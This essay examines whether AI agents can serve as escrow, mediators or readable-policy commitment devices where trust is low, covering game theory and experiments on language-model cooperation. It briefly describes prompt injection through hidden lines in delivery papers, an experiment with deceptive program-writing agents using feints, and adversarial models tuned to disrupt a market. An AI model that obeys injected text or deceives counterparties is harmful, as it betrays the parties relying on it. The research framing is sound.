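# Can AI agents serve as commitment devices where social trust is low?

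## What is a commitment device, and why does it matter where trust is low?

A commitment device is an arrangement that makes breaking a promise impossible or not worthwhile. A deposit on a rented flat is one, and so is a signed contract in a country whose courts work. Much trade depends on such arrangements, because one side usually has to pay, ship or build first and needs some reason to expect the other to do its part. In many places the usual reasons are missing, because people expect strangers to cheat and expect much the same of the judges, officials and agents whose job is to stop the cheating. An AI agent, meaning software that can plan and carry out tasks in the open world, might do part of that job instead if both sides could check how it will behave.

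Suppose a buyer values some goods at 140 and a seller can supply them at a cost of 60. They agree on a price of 100, which the buyer must pay first. If the seller delivers, each gains 40. If the seller keeps the money and sends nothing, the seller gains 100 and the buyer loses 100. If the buyer thinks the seller is honest with probability *p*, the buyer's expected gain from paying is 40*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 140*p* − 100, which is positive only when *p* is above 100/140, or about 71%. So even a buyer who thinks there is a two in three chance that the seller is honest will refuse to pay, and the two miss out on a joint gain of 80.

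Whether the trade happens depends on how honest buyers think sellers are. If nine in ten sellers are honest but buyers think only six in ten are, the trade still fails. Making the seller go first doesn't help much, because the seller then has to trust the buyer. The seller would risk 60 to get 100, and so would need to be 60% sure that the buyer would pay, which is less certainty than the buyer needed when going first.

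### Commitment and credibility

The classic account of how people bind themselves is the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which describes commitment as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Merely claiming that $16,000 is the limit won't convince the seller. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than the house is worth, so a seller who can see the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

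There the buyer uses commitment to gain an advantage. A promise uses it to help people cooperate. Schelling argued that parties need a promise whenever their agreement leaves an incentive to cheat. In the trade above that incentive is 60, the cost that the seller saves by not delivering. His illustration is the corporation's legal "right" to be sued. It looks like a burden, yet "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise", since nobody would lend to a company that could not be sued. A seller whom nobody can punish has the same problem, however honest. A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to expect will be kept.

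In *Institutions and Credible Commitment*, the economic historian Douglass North uses the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle's distinction between two kinds of credible commitment. A commitment is credible in the motivational sense if the person still wants to honour it when the time comes, and in the imperative sense if the person cannot do anything else, like Ulysses tied to the mast. A fine of 70 for not delivering would give the seller's promise motivational credibility. Locking the 100 away from the seller until the goods arrived would come closer to the imperative kind.

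Schelling also noticed that the buyer's commitment can be undone, because the seller of the house can pay the third party who holds the bet a modest sum to release the buyer. Any intermediary who holds someone else's commitment can be offered a similar payment.

### What makes the seller's promise good

Reputation keeps sellers honest when they expect to trade again. Suppose that after each sale there is a chance *d* of another on the same terms, and that a seller who cheats once never sells again. Honest trading is then worth 40/(1 − *d*) in total, against 100 for cheating now, so honesty is at least as profitable once *d* reaches 0.6. This assumes that buyers always find out about cheating. If they discover only half of it, the chance of another sale has to be at least 0.75. Schelling argued that people can pledge a reputation only where others see both the pledge and the outcome. A village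 shop meets that requirement automatically, but a seller who can open a new account under a new name does not.

If the goods can be divided, the parties can split one trade into a series of smaller ones, so that cheating on one puts the later ones at risk. Schelling imagined two people who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. If they give the money in small installments, neither risks losing more than one installment. The buyer could likewise purchase ten lots at 10 each. This doesn't work for a single machine, and the seller is again free to cheat on the tenth lot because no trades follow it.

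Courts deter cheating through penalties, whereas reputation deters it through lost business. If a cheated buyer gets the 100 back with probability *c*, cheating costs the seller 100*c* on average and saves 60, so *c* must be at least 60% to deter it. To get the money back, the buyer must prove the case, find a judge the seller has not bribed, win, and then collect. If each of these four steps succeeds 85% of the time, all four succeed only 52% of the time, which is below the 60% needed. A seller with no assets can ignore the judgment. The seller also knows that the buyer will not sue if suing costs more than the buyer can expect to recover.

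An intermediary can change the order of events. The buyer gives the 100 to an agent, the seller ships once the agent confirms that it has the money, and the agent then pays the seller. A seller who ships nothing now gets nothing, compared with 40 for delivering, so the buyer relies on the agent's honesty instead of the seller's. If the agent might disappear with the money, the buyer again needs 71% confidence, this time in the agent, or 75% if the agent charges the buyer a fee of 5. The seller might also bribe the agent to release the money without a delivery. This would save the seller 60, so the seller could offer any bribe below 60 and still do better than by delivering. An agent with thousands of clients has reason to refuse, because its business is worth more than the bribe. Schelling imagined institutions of this kind, whose success would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

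### How far people trust strangers

Social trust is how far people expect strangers and public institutions to deal honestly with them. The best-known measure of trust in strangers is a World Values Survey question in which people choose between "most people can be trusted" and the view that one needs to be very careful. In the latest complete wave of the survey, from 2017 to 2022, about 2% of respondents in Zimbabwe chose the trusting answer, compared with 5% in Colombia, 12% in Romania, 40% in the United States, 61% in the Netherlands and 65% in China.

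*World Values Survey* (2026), by diaNEOsis, the research organisation that runs the survey in Greece, puts the share of Greeks who say most people can be trusted at 14.2% in the new wave, about six points higher than in 2017. The share ranges from 21.2% in Attica, the region around Athens, to 5.5% in Northern Greece. Respondents also rated the amount of corruption at 8.1 out of 10 and the likelihood of punishment for bribery or favouritism at 4.2. A buyer who shares those views has reason to doubt both the seller and the enforcer.

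The exact percentages deserve some caution because surveys can disagree. Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don't around the world* (2025) reports on 25 countries, with 83% of Swedes, 55% of Americans and 14% of Turks saying that most people can be trusted. The median was 59% across the high-income countries and 27% across the middle-income ones. Turkey's figure is the same in the World Values Survey's seventh wave, but Indonesia's is about 5% there and 53% in Pew's survey. Some of that gap may be real change, since Pew's figure for Indonesia rose by 12 points in a year, but wording probably matters too. Pew's alternative answer is that most people can't be trusted, while the World Values Survey's is that you need to be very careful, and a person can think most people honest and still be careful. Neither question measures *p*, because "most" means only more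 than half and the buyer needs 71%.

The World Values Survey's *Trust in a Changing World* (2026), which uses the survey's own data and regional barometers, reports that trust in institutions has fallen sharply worldwide, while the picture for trust between people is mixed. It describes the erosion as worst in low-income countries and among the young.

There is experimental evidence that corrupt institutions make people warier of strangers. *Corrupt Third-Parties Undermine Trust and Cooperation Between People*, by Spadaro, Molho and colleagues, reports five studies. In the first, 540 people watched a player report private die rolls in a game that paid out when the report matched another player's. Some saw an implausible ten matches in ten rolls, and others saw only one. Most then learned that the player would police their next game, with the power to fine, and everyone rated their trust in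 a new partner who had no part in the dice game. Those with the cheat as enforcer averaged 4.50 on the trust scale, compared with 4.80 for those whose enforcer was honest or unknown. The effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and a second study with 503 people found nearly the same. In the other three studies, the researchers measured how dishonest each participant thought the enforcer was instead of assigning an honest or dishonest one, so some participants being more suspicious in general could explain part of the link.

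Better institutions seem to raise trust. In *Institutional Quality, Culture, and Norms of Cooperation*, Cassar, d'Adda and Grosjean (2014) had 346 people in Italy and Kosovo play a market game under randomly assigned legal institutions, with a trust game without enforcement before and after. Trust and trustworthiness rose among those who had traded under the better institutions. Outside the laboratory, trust seems to change more slowly. *A sticky trait*, a study of 2,668 Swedes living abroad, found that trust fell slightly with length of stay in countries with high corruption and weak rule of law, mainly among those who had arrived aged 30 or younger. If adults change that slowly, lifelong distrust is unlikely to fade quickly either.

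Experiments in Germany and Romania suggest that people want more than honesty from an institution. In *Inefficiency is worse for cooperation than corruption*, Povitkina, Martinangeli and Jagers (2026) let members of a group pay into a common fund. In one condition an administrator could pocket some of the money, and in the other the system lost it. Contributors lost the same amount either way. The researchers expected theft to do more damage, but people contributed much less when the system was wasteful. The experiments measured contributions to a fund and provide little direct evidence about trust in strangers, but they suggest that an intermediary that never steals but often blunders could drive people away faster than a dishonest one.

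### Escrow, arbitration and procurement oversight

A few occupations do much of the work of holding people to their word. An escrow agent holds the money until the goods arrive, as in the trade above. An arbitrator is a private judge whom the parties agree to in advance. If the buyer says that the goods arrived broken and the seller says that they left whole, the arbitrator reads the papers and rules. A procurement auditor watches a public body that buys roads or medicines, and checks whether the contract went to the bid that the published rules favour and whether the supplier delivered. Clients cannot easily inspect the judgement of any of these people, so suspicion alone is enough to stop them working, even if they are blameless. A seller who believes that the buyer's cousin runs the escrow office will not ship. A small firm that expects the arbitrator to favour a large one, because it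 brings repeat business, will refuse the arbitration clause. Once builders think that the auditor takes bribes, some pay them and the honest ones stop bidding. *Enhancing feelings of security* argues from earlier research that what institutions do for trust between people depends on whether people see the institutions as legitimate and trustworthy.

### An AI agent in the intermediary's place

The proposal is to give the job to an AI intermediary, an AI agent that holds, decides or checks something on the parties' behalf. It would follow a stated policy, a published set of rules that outsiders can check. In the trade, the agent would hold the 100, pay the seller when the courier's record and the buyer's photographs show that the right goods arrived, and otherwise refund the buyer after thirty days. A human escrow agent can publish the same rules, but relatives or debts may influence that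 person's decisions, and nobody can test a person on ten thousand invented disputes beforehand, as they can with software. Schelling described an earlier version of the idea, a bargaining agent whose instructions are visible to the other side and hard or impossible to change.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) include commitment devices among the systems they think a world of AI agents will need, alongside certification, which means making, verifying and, if necessary, revoking claims about an agent. They argue that training an agent to behave well may not be enough for the people who deal with it, who will want assurance from outside the agent. They mainly consider agreements between AI agents. Game theory has a result for this setting, called program equilibrium, about programs that can read one another. Using an agent to hold two people who distrust each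 other to their word is harder, because the people cannot read a program and may not want to rely on one.

Somebody also has to build the agent and pay for the computers it runs on. The controller is anyone who can change, replace or stop the agent, or feed it false inputs. If the buyer thinks the controller is a thief, the 71% test applies to the controller. So the arrangement makes the seller's commitment credible only under four conditions.

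1. The parties know the policy. Both can read the rules before any money moves, or can get someone they trust to read them.
2. The policy they know is the one running. A controller could publish a fair set of rules and operate another.
3. The agent follows the policy. A language model takes its instructions in ordinary words and can misapply them, and a seller might hide a line in the delivery papers telling the agent to release the money, a trick known as prompt injection.
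4. Nobody can change the policy unnoticed. North and Barry Weingast made the equivalent point about kings in their study of seventeenth-century England, which PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments* summarises: rules that a sovereign can readily revise have very different effects from identical rules that the sovereign cannot touch. A seller who ships on Monday under a thirty-day refund rule needs to know that it will not be a three-day rule on Tuesday.

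## What does game theory say agents can achieve when they can read each other's policies?

When all four of those conditions hold, each side can read the other's policy and knows that it is the policy that will run. Game theorists have shown that two strangers who meet once can then cooperate without a court or any prospect of meeting again.

The usual test case is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The trade in the last section has the same structure if the buyer and seller send the money and goods on the same day, because each would rather not send, whatever the other does.

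In this game, if you cooperate with probability *q* and the other player cooperates with probability *g*, your average payoff is 1 + 2*g* − *q*. The other player's cooperation adds 2 to your payoff, and your own subtracts 1. If your choice can't affect *g*, you do best with *q* = 0, and two players who reason this way each get 1, when both could have had 2 by cooperating. Readable policies help because they let *g* depend on *q*.

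### Programs that cooperate with their copies

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a computer program instead of a move, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the simplest cooperative example, each player submits a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

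When both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. The punishment comes in the same encounter, so it doesn't depend on the players meeting again. The economist Preston McAfee described the program in 1984, and J. V. Howard did in 1988 (Oesterheld 2022, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*).

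Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs of the same type can support any outcome the players could reach by choosing separately, provided that nobody gets less than their threat point. A player's threat point is the most that player can secure when everyone else is trying to keep the payoff down. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1. Each program plays its part in the agreed outcome if all the programs match, and otherwise does whatever hurts the deviator most. Economists call this a folk theorem, after similar results about players who meet repeatedly.

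The theorem covers unfair outcomes too. Suppose one player always cooperates and the other does so 60% of the time. By the formula, the first earns 1.2 and the second 2.4. The first accepts this because it would otherwise earn 1. If the second cooperated only 50% of the time, the first would earn 1 and have nothing to lose by leaving. So readable programs can enforce an unfair bargain between strangers as firmly as a fair one, and the theorem doesn't predict which they will get.

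Programs that randomise independently cannot reach some fair bargains. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives a game in which two rivals can each fight or give way. If both fight they get 2 each, if both give way they get nothing, and if only one gives way the other takes 10. A fair solution is to toss a coin for the 10, which gives each an average of 5. Two programs that randomise independently and treat both players alike can average at most 3.125 each, by fighting five times in eight. The paper's commitment devices reach 5 by generating the coin toss jointly, so that neither player can rig it.

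In practice, the copy-only program also fails to cooperate with programs that differ from it only in wording. If one player adds a comment or an extra space, or writes "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", both players defect even though they meant the same thing. Two firms that wrote their agents separately would almost never produce identical code. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) calls the equilibrium "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice".

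### Cooperation that survives rewording

Mihaly Barasz and colleagues published one fix in 2014, a program called FairBot that ignores the wording of the other program and tries to prove what it will do. FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, this seems circular, since what each does depends on what it can prove about the other.

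Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this circularity. By the theorem, a proof system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Here S is the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If S had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so S would be true. The proof system can prove this too, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. Each program then finds the proof and cooperates.

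The outcome depends on what the programs search for. If two programs each looked for a proof that the other would defect, defected if they found one, and otherwise cooperated, they would defect against each other by the same logic, as Oesterheld explains in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan (2026). No real program can search through every possible proof, but Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that programs looking for proofs of cooperation still cooperate when they check only proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough.

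Oesterheld's own repair uses no proofs. With a small probability *e*, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the result. Without that chance of cooperating outright, two copies of the program would simulate each other forever. When two of these grounded programs meet, each simulation starts another until some program in the chain cooperates without simulating, and every program above it copies that cooperation. Both players therefore cooperate with certainty, after about 1/*e* runs on average, or a hundred if *e* is 1%.

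Could an opponent do better by cheating? Suppose that the opponent's program cooperates with probability *q* when it meets the grounded program. The grounded program cooperates outright with probability *e* and copies a simulated move the rest of the time, so its own chance of cooperating is *e* + (1 − *e*)*q*. With that in place of *g*, the opponent earns

1 + 2*e* + *q*(1 − 2*e*).

If *e* is 0.1, an opponent who always defects earns 1.2, one who cooperates half the time earns 1.6, and one who always cooperates earns 2. Full cooperation is the best reply whenever *e* is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2 every opponent earns 2, and above it defecting is the best reply, because the program cooperates too often regardless of what the opponent does.

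The limit on *e* depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs in Oesterheld's note, 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for defecting alone, the program works for any *e* up to 2/3. In the trade by post, the buyer's payment raises the chance of delivery from *e* to 1. That increase must exceed the buyer's 71% threshold from the last section, so *e* must stay below about 29%.

Oesterheld proved that the two repairs, the proof-based program and the grounded one, cooperate with each other. The copy-only program defects against both. This is encouraging for firms that build their agents independently, though each firm would still have to choose one of the robust designs.

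Both repairs have weaknesses. When the grounded program faces others like itself, it can run only one simulation at a time, because with two the chain of simulations may branch for ever. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, it therefore works poorly with more than two players. As for proofs, Oesterheld doubts that people can prove much about the programs they actually use. Present-day AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that someone wrote out. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, compares them to brains and notes that researchers have mapped all 302 neurons of a small worm but still mostly cannot explain how it works.

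Simulation requires less, because you can run a system without understanding it. But the other side must hand over a working copy, and a firm may refuse if the copy would show a rival how it bargains. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that mutual transparency of this kind had yet to find practical applications. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to make it practical in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* by writing policies as ordinary source code and having language models read them.

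### Mediators

A buyer and a seller who meet in a market won't write programs for each other to read, but they could hand the decision to one agent with a published plan. Game theorists call this agent a mediator, and it is the closest thing in the theory to an AI intermediary. A mediator can offer to play on someone's behalf but has no power over anyone who declines.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator's plan can have just two rules. If both players delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that player. The table shows the payoffs, with yours first.

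| You | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Delegate | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The last two rows show that delegating is never worse than defecting. It gives you the same payoff if the other player doesn't use the mediator, and 2 instead of 1 if the other player also delegates.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the same structure with a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. If the lawyers know each other's types, hiring a flexible one is never worse than any alternative, and if both spouses do so, they reach the cooperative settlement. Hiring a lawyer is optional because Kalai and colleagues require that every player be free to play the original game without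 commitment.

A related study by Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz concentrates on strong equilibria, which no group of players can profitably abandon together. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), every player submits a move and says whether the mediator may change it. Instead of following a fixed plan for each game, the mediator then picks the moves that give the delegating players the highest total payoff without leaving any of them worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is a strong equilibrium for both players to delegate and receive 2 each.

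Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in all these games. If the other player will defect whatever you submit, no program or mediator can earn you more than 1. The folk theorem implies this, because 1 is the threat point and every feasible payoff from there up can be an equilibrium. So for the device to work, each side has to expect the other to use it, and that expectation is itself a form of trust.

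With a perfect mediator, you need very little trust in the other player, since delegating never leaves you worse off than defecting. But suppose there is a chance *m* that the mediator will betray you by cooperating on your behalf while the other side defects, and a chance *t* that the other player will delegate rather than defect. Delegating is worth (1 − *m*)(1 + *t*) to you and defecting is worth 1, so you should delegate only if *t* is above *m*/(1 − *m*). If *m* is 10%, an 11% chance that the other player delegates is enough. If *m* is 40%, you need 67%, and at 50% no level of confidence in the other player is enough. People who distrust institutions and also assume that their neighbours distrust them have two reasons not to delegate, and each strengthens the other.

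### What the theorems take for granted

Tennenholtz assumes that both programs run on a shared computer, which stops a player from showing the other side one program and running a different one. Tennenholtz remarks that one may view the computer as a mediator, so even program equilibrium has an intermediary, and the players have to trust whoever operates the machine. Tennenholtz notes that the computer need not have the authority to carry out the moves that the programs select, so a program can output "deliver" while the goods stay in the warehouse. An agent that holds the buyer's money can at least release or return it, but the seller still has to ship the goods.

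If a player can swap programs between the inspection and the move, *g* no longer depends on the program the other player saw, and each player gets 1 again. Leskelä adds that even a fully readable system might have changed something else beforehand, such as the environment it will act in, and that checking for this would take a lot of resources.

An AI intermediary's policy is usually public, while the people who deal with it keep their thoughts private. The policy is therefore a first move to which others respond. In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell showed, in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, that the advantage of committing first can disappear if the other side observes the commitment with even a slight error, such as a small chance of misreading the agent's program.

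In the trade, suppose the seller installs either an agent that delivers when paid or one that keeps the money, and the buyer's inspection identifies the agent correctly 99% of the time. If everyone is certain the seller will install the honest agent, the buyer will attribute any report of a dishonest one to the 1% error and pay anyway. But then the seller would gain by installing the dishonest agent, making 100 instead of 40, so the buyer cannot be certain that the seller will install the honest one.

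Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that something very close to full commitment survives if the players may randomise. In this example, there is an equilibrium in which the seller installs the honest agent 99.6% of the time, and the buyer always pays after a good report and pays 39% of the time after a bad one. The seller stays honest because buyers often refuse to pay after a bad report, even though most bad reports are false. The inspection must also be reasonably accurate. If its reports are right less than 71% of the time, the seller does better with the dishonest agent even when buyers refuse to pay after every bad report.

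In the limiting case, the other side cannot observe the delegation at all. A seller who privately instructs a lawyer always to deliver gives the buyer no reason to pay. The buyer's decision can't depend on an instruction the buyer never sees, so the seller loses nothing by giving the opposite one. A later section covers methods for checking which policy an AI intermediary is running, such as signed reports from the computer's hardware.

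### Threats, cartels and bribes

Commitment works just as well for people who want to do harm. Hammond and colleagues call it "dual-use" and give ransomware as one example. A criminal who has locked a company's files promises to unlock them once paid, so the victim is like a buyer who must pay before the goods arrive. Some victims refuse because they don't believe the promise. If the criminal could give the key to an agent that verifiably released it on payment, more victims would pay, and the crime would be more profitable.

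Commitment makes threats more credible too. Blackmailers often have no wish to carry out a threat once the victim has refused, since that brings trouble and no money, and a victim who knows this can call the bluff. That defence fails against an agent that will carry out the threat regardless. If several parties can make such commitments, each has a reason to commit first, and they may end up bound to demands that cannot all be met. Hammond and colleagues discuss this danger as a "commitment race".

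They also describe Perimeter, the Soviet system that would have guaranteed a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. It was meant to deter an attack, but it would have left little chance of stopping a launch that began by mistake. Keeping a person in charge is a safeguard, but a threat or promise that someone can cancel is less credible, and people don't always use the power they have. In 2003 a US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard, although its operators had a minute to override it. An escrow agent raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If someone can override it to correct a wrong payment, a dishonest seller could bribe that person to misuse the override.

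Cartels also need commitment, and shops can get it by promising to match competitors' prices. Suppose two retailers with no costs share 100 customers, each willing to pay up to $10. If both charge $10, each makes $500. Either could drop to $9, take every customer and make $900, which is why secret price agreements tend to break down. But if both advertise that they will match any competitor's price, a retailer who drops to $9 still gets only half the customers and makes $450, so neither does it. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such clauses, which look like promises to customers, make the monopoly price a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do. Builders bidding for a public road could keep prices high in the same way, using bidding agents that read each other's code.

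Bribery is the case that matters most where officials are corrupt, because a bribe is itself a trade between people who have reason to distrust each other. In the last section, the seller stood to save 60 by bribing the escrow agent to release the buyer's money without a delivery. If the agent takes a bribe of 40 in advance and then does nothing, the seller cannot sue and still has to deliver to get paid. The bribe is therefore worth offering only if the seller is more than two-thirds sure that the agent will keep the bargain. Some corrupt deals must fail for this reason, just as honest ones do. Leaving the 40 with software that paid it out only when the escrow money arrived would remove the seller's doubt.

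## Do language models cooperate when they are given readable policies, mediators or contracts?

Mediators and readable programs make cooperation possible between selfish players, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so the theory cannot predict which outcome players will reach. Researchers have tried to find out by having language models play the games.

An early test, *Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), let GPT-4 agents agree, before they moved, on a contract that penalized selfish play. The agents chose the size of the penalty and the game's code collected it. The contracts tripled the total reward in a prisoner's dilemma. They raised it by 40% in a public goods game, where players pay into a pot that grows by a fifth and is then split equally, so each does best by paying nothing. In one run, an agent rejected the contract and kept its money, others copied it,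 and the group gave up on contracts. In a more complicated game about picking apples without exhausting the supply, the gain was 33%, and agents did worse when they had more freedom over the terms.

### Six models and four dilemmas

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, with six players: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They played the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the last section, and a public goods game with three players. In a trust game, one player chose whether to invest money with another, who chose whether to share the proceeds. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price gained at the other's expense.

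Each prompt told the model to maximise its own points and gave the moves neutral labels so that the model could not recognise a famous game. The researchers ran every combination of models three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. The table gives the average scores, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average score | Score after selection |
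|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, showing the records of partners and of their past partners | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation, showing only partners' own records | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no arrangement in place, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Other experiments have found more cooperation. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 0% for Qwen to 100% for Claude in groups of identical models that had no manager and could not communicate. How often models cooperate without a mechanism seems to depend a lot on the model and the setup.

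The models had to design the mediators themselves. Each proposed a plan stating which move the mediator would make if one player delegated, if two did, and so on. The models then voted for as many plans as they liked, and each could delegate to the winner or play for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan defects for a lone delegator, like the one in the last section. A bad plan cooperates even then, so the other player can defect and earn 3 while the delegator gets 0.

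A contract attached a payment to each move and took effect only if every player accepted it. For example, a contract could require anyone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma to pay the other player 2. Against a cooperator, defecting would then earn 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating would earn 2. Against a defector, defecting would earn 1 because the two payments cancel, while cooperating would earn 0 + 2 = 2. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does, and this holds for any payment above 1.

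Most of the proposed mediators and contracts were sound. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate, although the rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. Cooperating was at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others did, under 94% of the contracts proposed for the public goods game and 81% of those for the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, every model except Claude proposed such contracts at most two-thirds of the time. The few bad designs did limited damage because the players needed only one good proposal and usually voted for it.

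Contracts scored higher than mediators overall almost entirely because of the public goods game, where contracts scored about 0.88 and mediators 0.47 on the same 0 to 1 scale. In each of the two-player games, the difference was less than 0.05. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator. With three players, a mediator that cooperates only when everyone delegates fails if any one player does not. An AI intermediary for a whole market would face this problem more often than one for a single buyer and seller.

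Contracts also allowed lopsided deals. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have earned if everyone had fully cooperated. Results varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Like readable programs, contracts between models of unequal skill can evidently lock in an unfair deal.

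The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn more. Without a mechanism, this switching removed what little cooperation there was. With a mediator, a contract or repeated play, it raised cooperation almost to the maximum, because the models that handled the mechanism badly lost their users. This result favors the mechanisms, but the simulation assumes that people choose models by their scores in these games. Qwen was the cheapest model to run, so many people in a real market would keep using it.

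### A market with cheats in it

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested similar mechanisms in a setting closer to trade. Eighteen copies of the model DeepSeek-V3 each made one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 to make and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it. The agents bartered by message, and an agent that accepted an offer could take the goods and send nothing back. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added programs that always cheated, until they made up 16 of the 34 traders.

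The honest agents earned an average of 1,556 each with a mediator, compared with 1,209 when they could only send messages. With contracts they earned 1,130, less than with messages alone, which is the opposite of the ranking in *CoopEval*. An agent could hand a trade to the mediator in one free step, but a contract needed a proposal and a signature and carried a penalty of 6 for breach. The agents let many contracts lapse and broke 21% of those that fell due. They completed only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with messages alone. A mechanism that works in a one-move game can apparently fail in a market because it is cumbersome to use.

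Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats with language models and rewrote the models' instructions six times to make them more destructive. The most effective version of the attack combined real trades from the public record with claims about the traders' motives that nobody could check, and it lowered the honest agents' earnings by 13.3%. However, they ran each condition only once, and the first version appeared to raise earnings by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that those attackers gave honest agents more partners to trade with. The rise could equally be chance, and if so, the 13.3% loss could be mostly chance too.

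### Programs that read each other

Program equilibrium, unlike a mediator, requires players to understand each other's policies. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can do this.

Researchers took 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked each model to predict, from the code alone, whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They checked the predictions by running the programs. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing names from the code. It was still right 84% of the time when they replaced every name with a meaningless string, so it was not relying on the names. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict.

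If the buyer's inspection in the last section's trade were right only 88% of the time, the trade would still have an equilibrium in which the seller installs the honest agent about 95% of the time. An honest seller would then make about 91% of the possible sales and lose the rest to false alarms. But unlike a dishonest seller, the people who wrote the 239 programs were not trying to fool a reader.

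The second experiment did include deception. Copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played each other in the prisoner's dilemma and in a coin-collecting game on a grid, where taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2 points. A match had ten rounds. In each round, both agents wrote a new program that played ten turns. From the second round on, they could first study the other's previous program. The programs could also read each other's code as they ran. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive wherever it would help.

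The deceptive agents wrote more code that tried to exploit the opponent, and only they often used feints (code that seemed designed mainly to mislead). Like the pure score-maximisers, they took some points from the cooperative agents, but, surprisingly, they did not earn substantially more than their opponents. The cooperative agents protected themselves by writing defences against what they had seen in their opponents' code.

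In a simulation of selection, score-maximisers took over the entire population in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so which type survives depends on the starting mix. This is discouraging for places where cheating is already common.

It is hard to tell how much the readable code contributed to cooperation, because the players met repeatedly and could have sustained cooperation without seeing each other's programs. The programs mostly read code in the first round and afterwards relied more on the record of play. Simple tit-for-tat strategies also did well in the prisoner's dilemma without reading any code. A one-shot version would be a cleaner test of program equilibrium.

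### Policies in ordinary language

Few buyers or sellers can read Python. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) had players submit policies in plain English instead. In a dictator game, one player decides how to divide some money and the other must accept the division. The model Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' policies and applied the dictator's, either splitting 60 units equally or keeping them all for the dictator. The nine policies totaled about 500 words, and each was paired with every policy, including itself, for 81 decisions.

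The winner was a policy called Mirror, which shares with a recipient only if the recipient would share with it. "I always TAKE" came last, and "I always SHARE" came second to last. These rankings depend on Glass's assumption that each extra unit is worth less to a player than the one before. Under this assumption, sharing lowers the dictator's utility by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. If every unit were worth the same, the players would gain nothing jointly by splitting the money.

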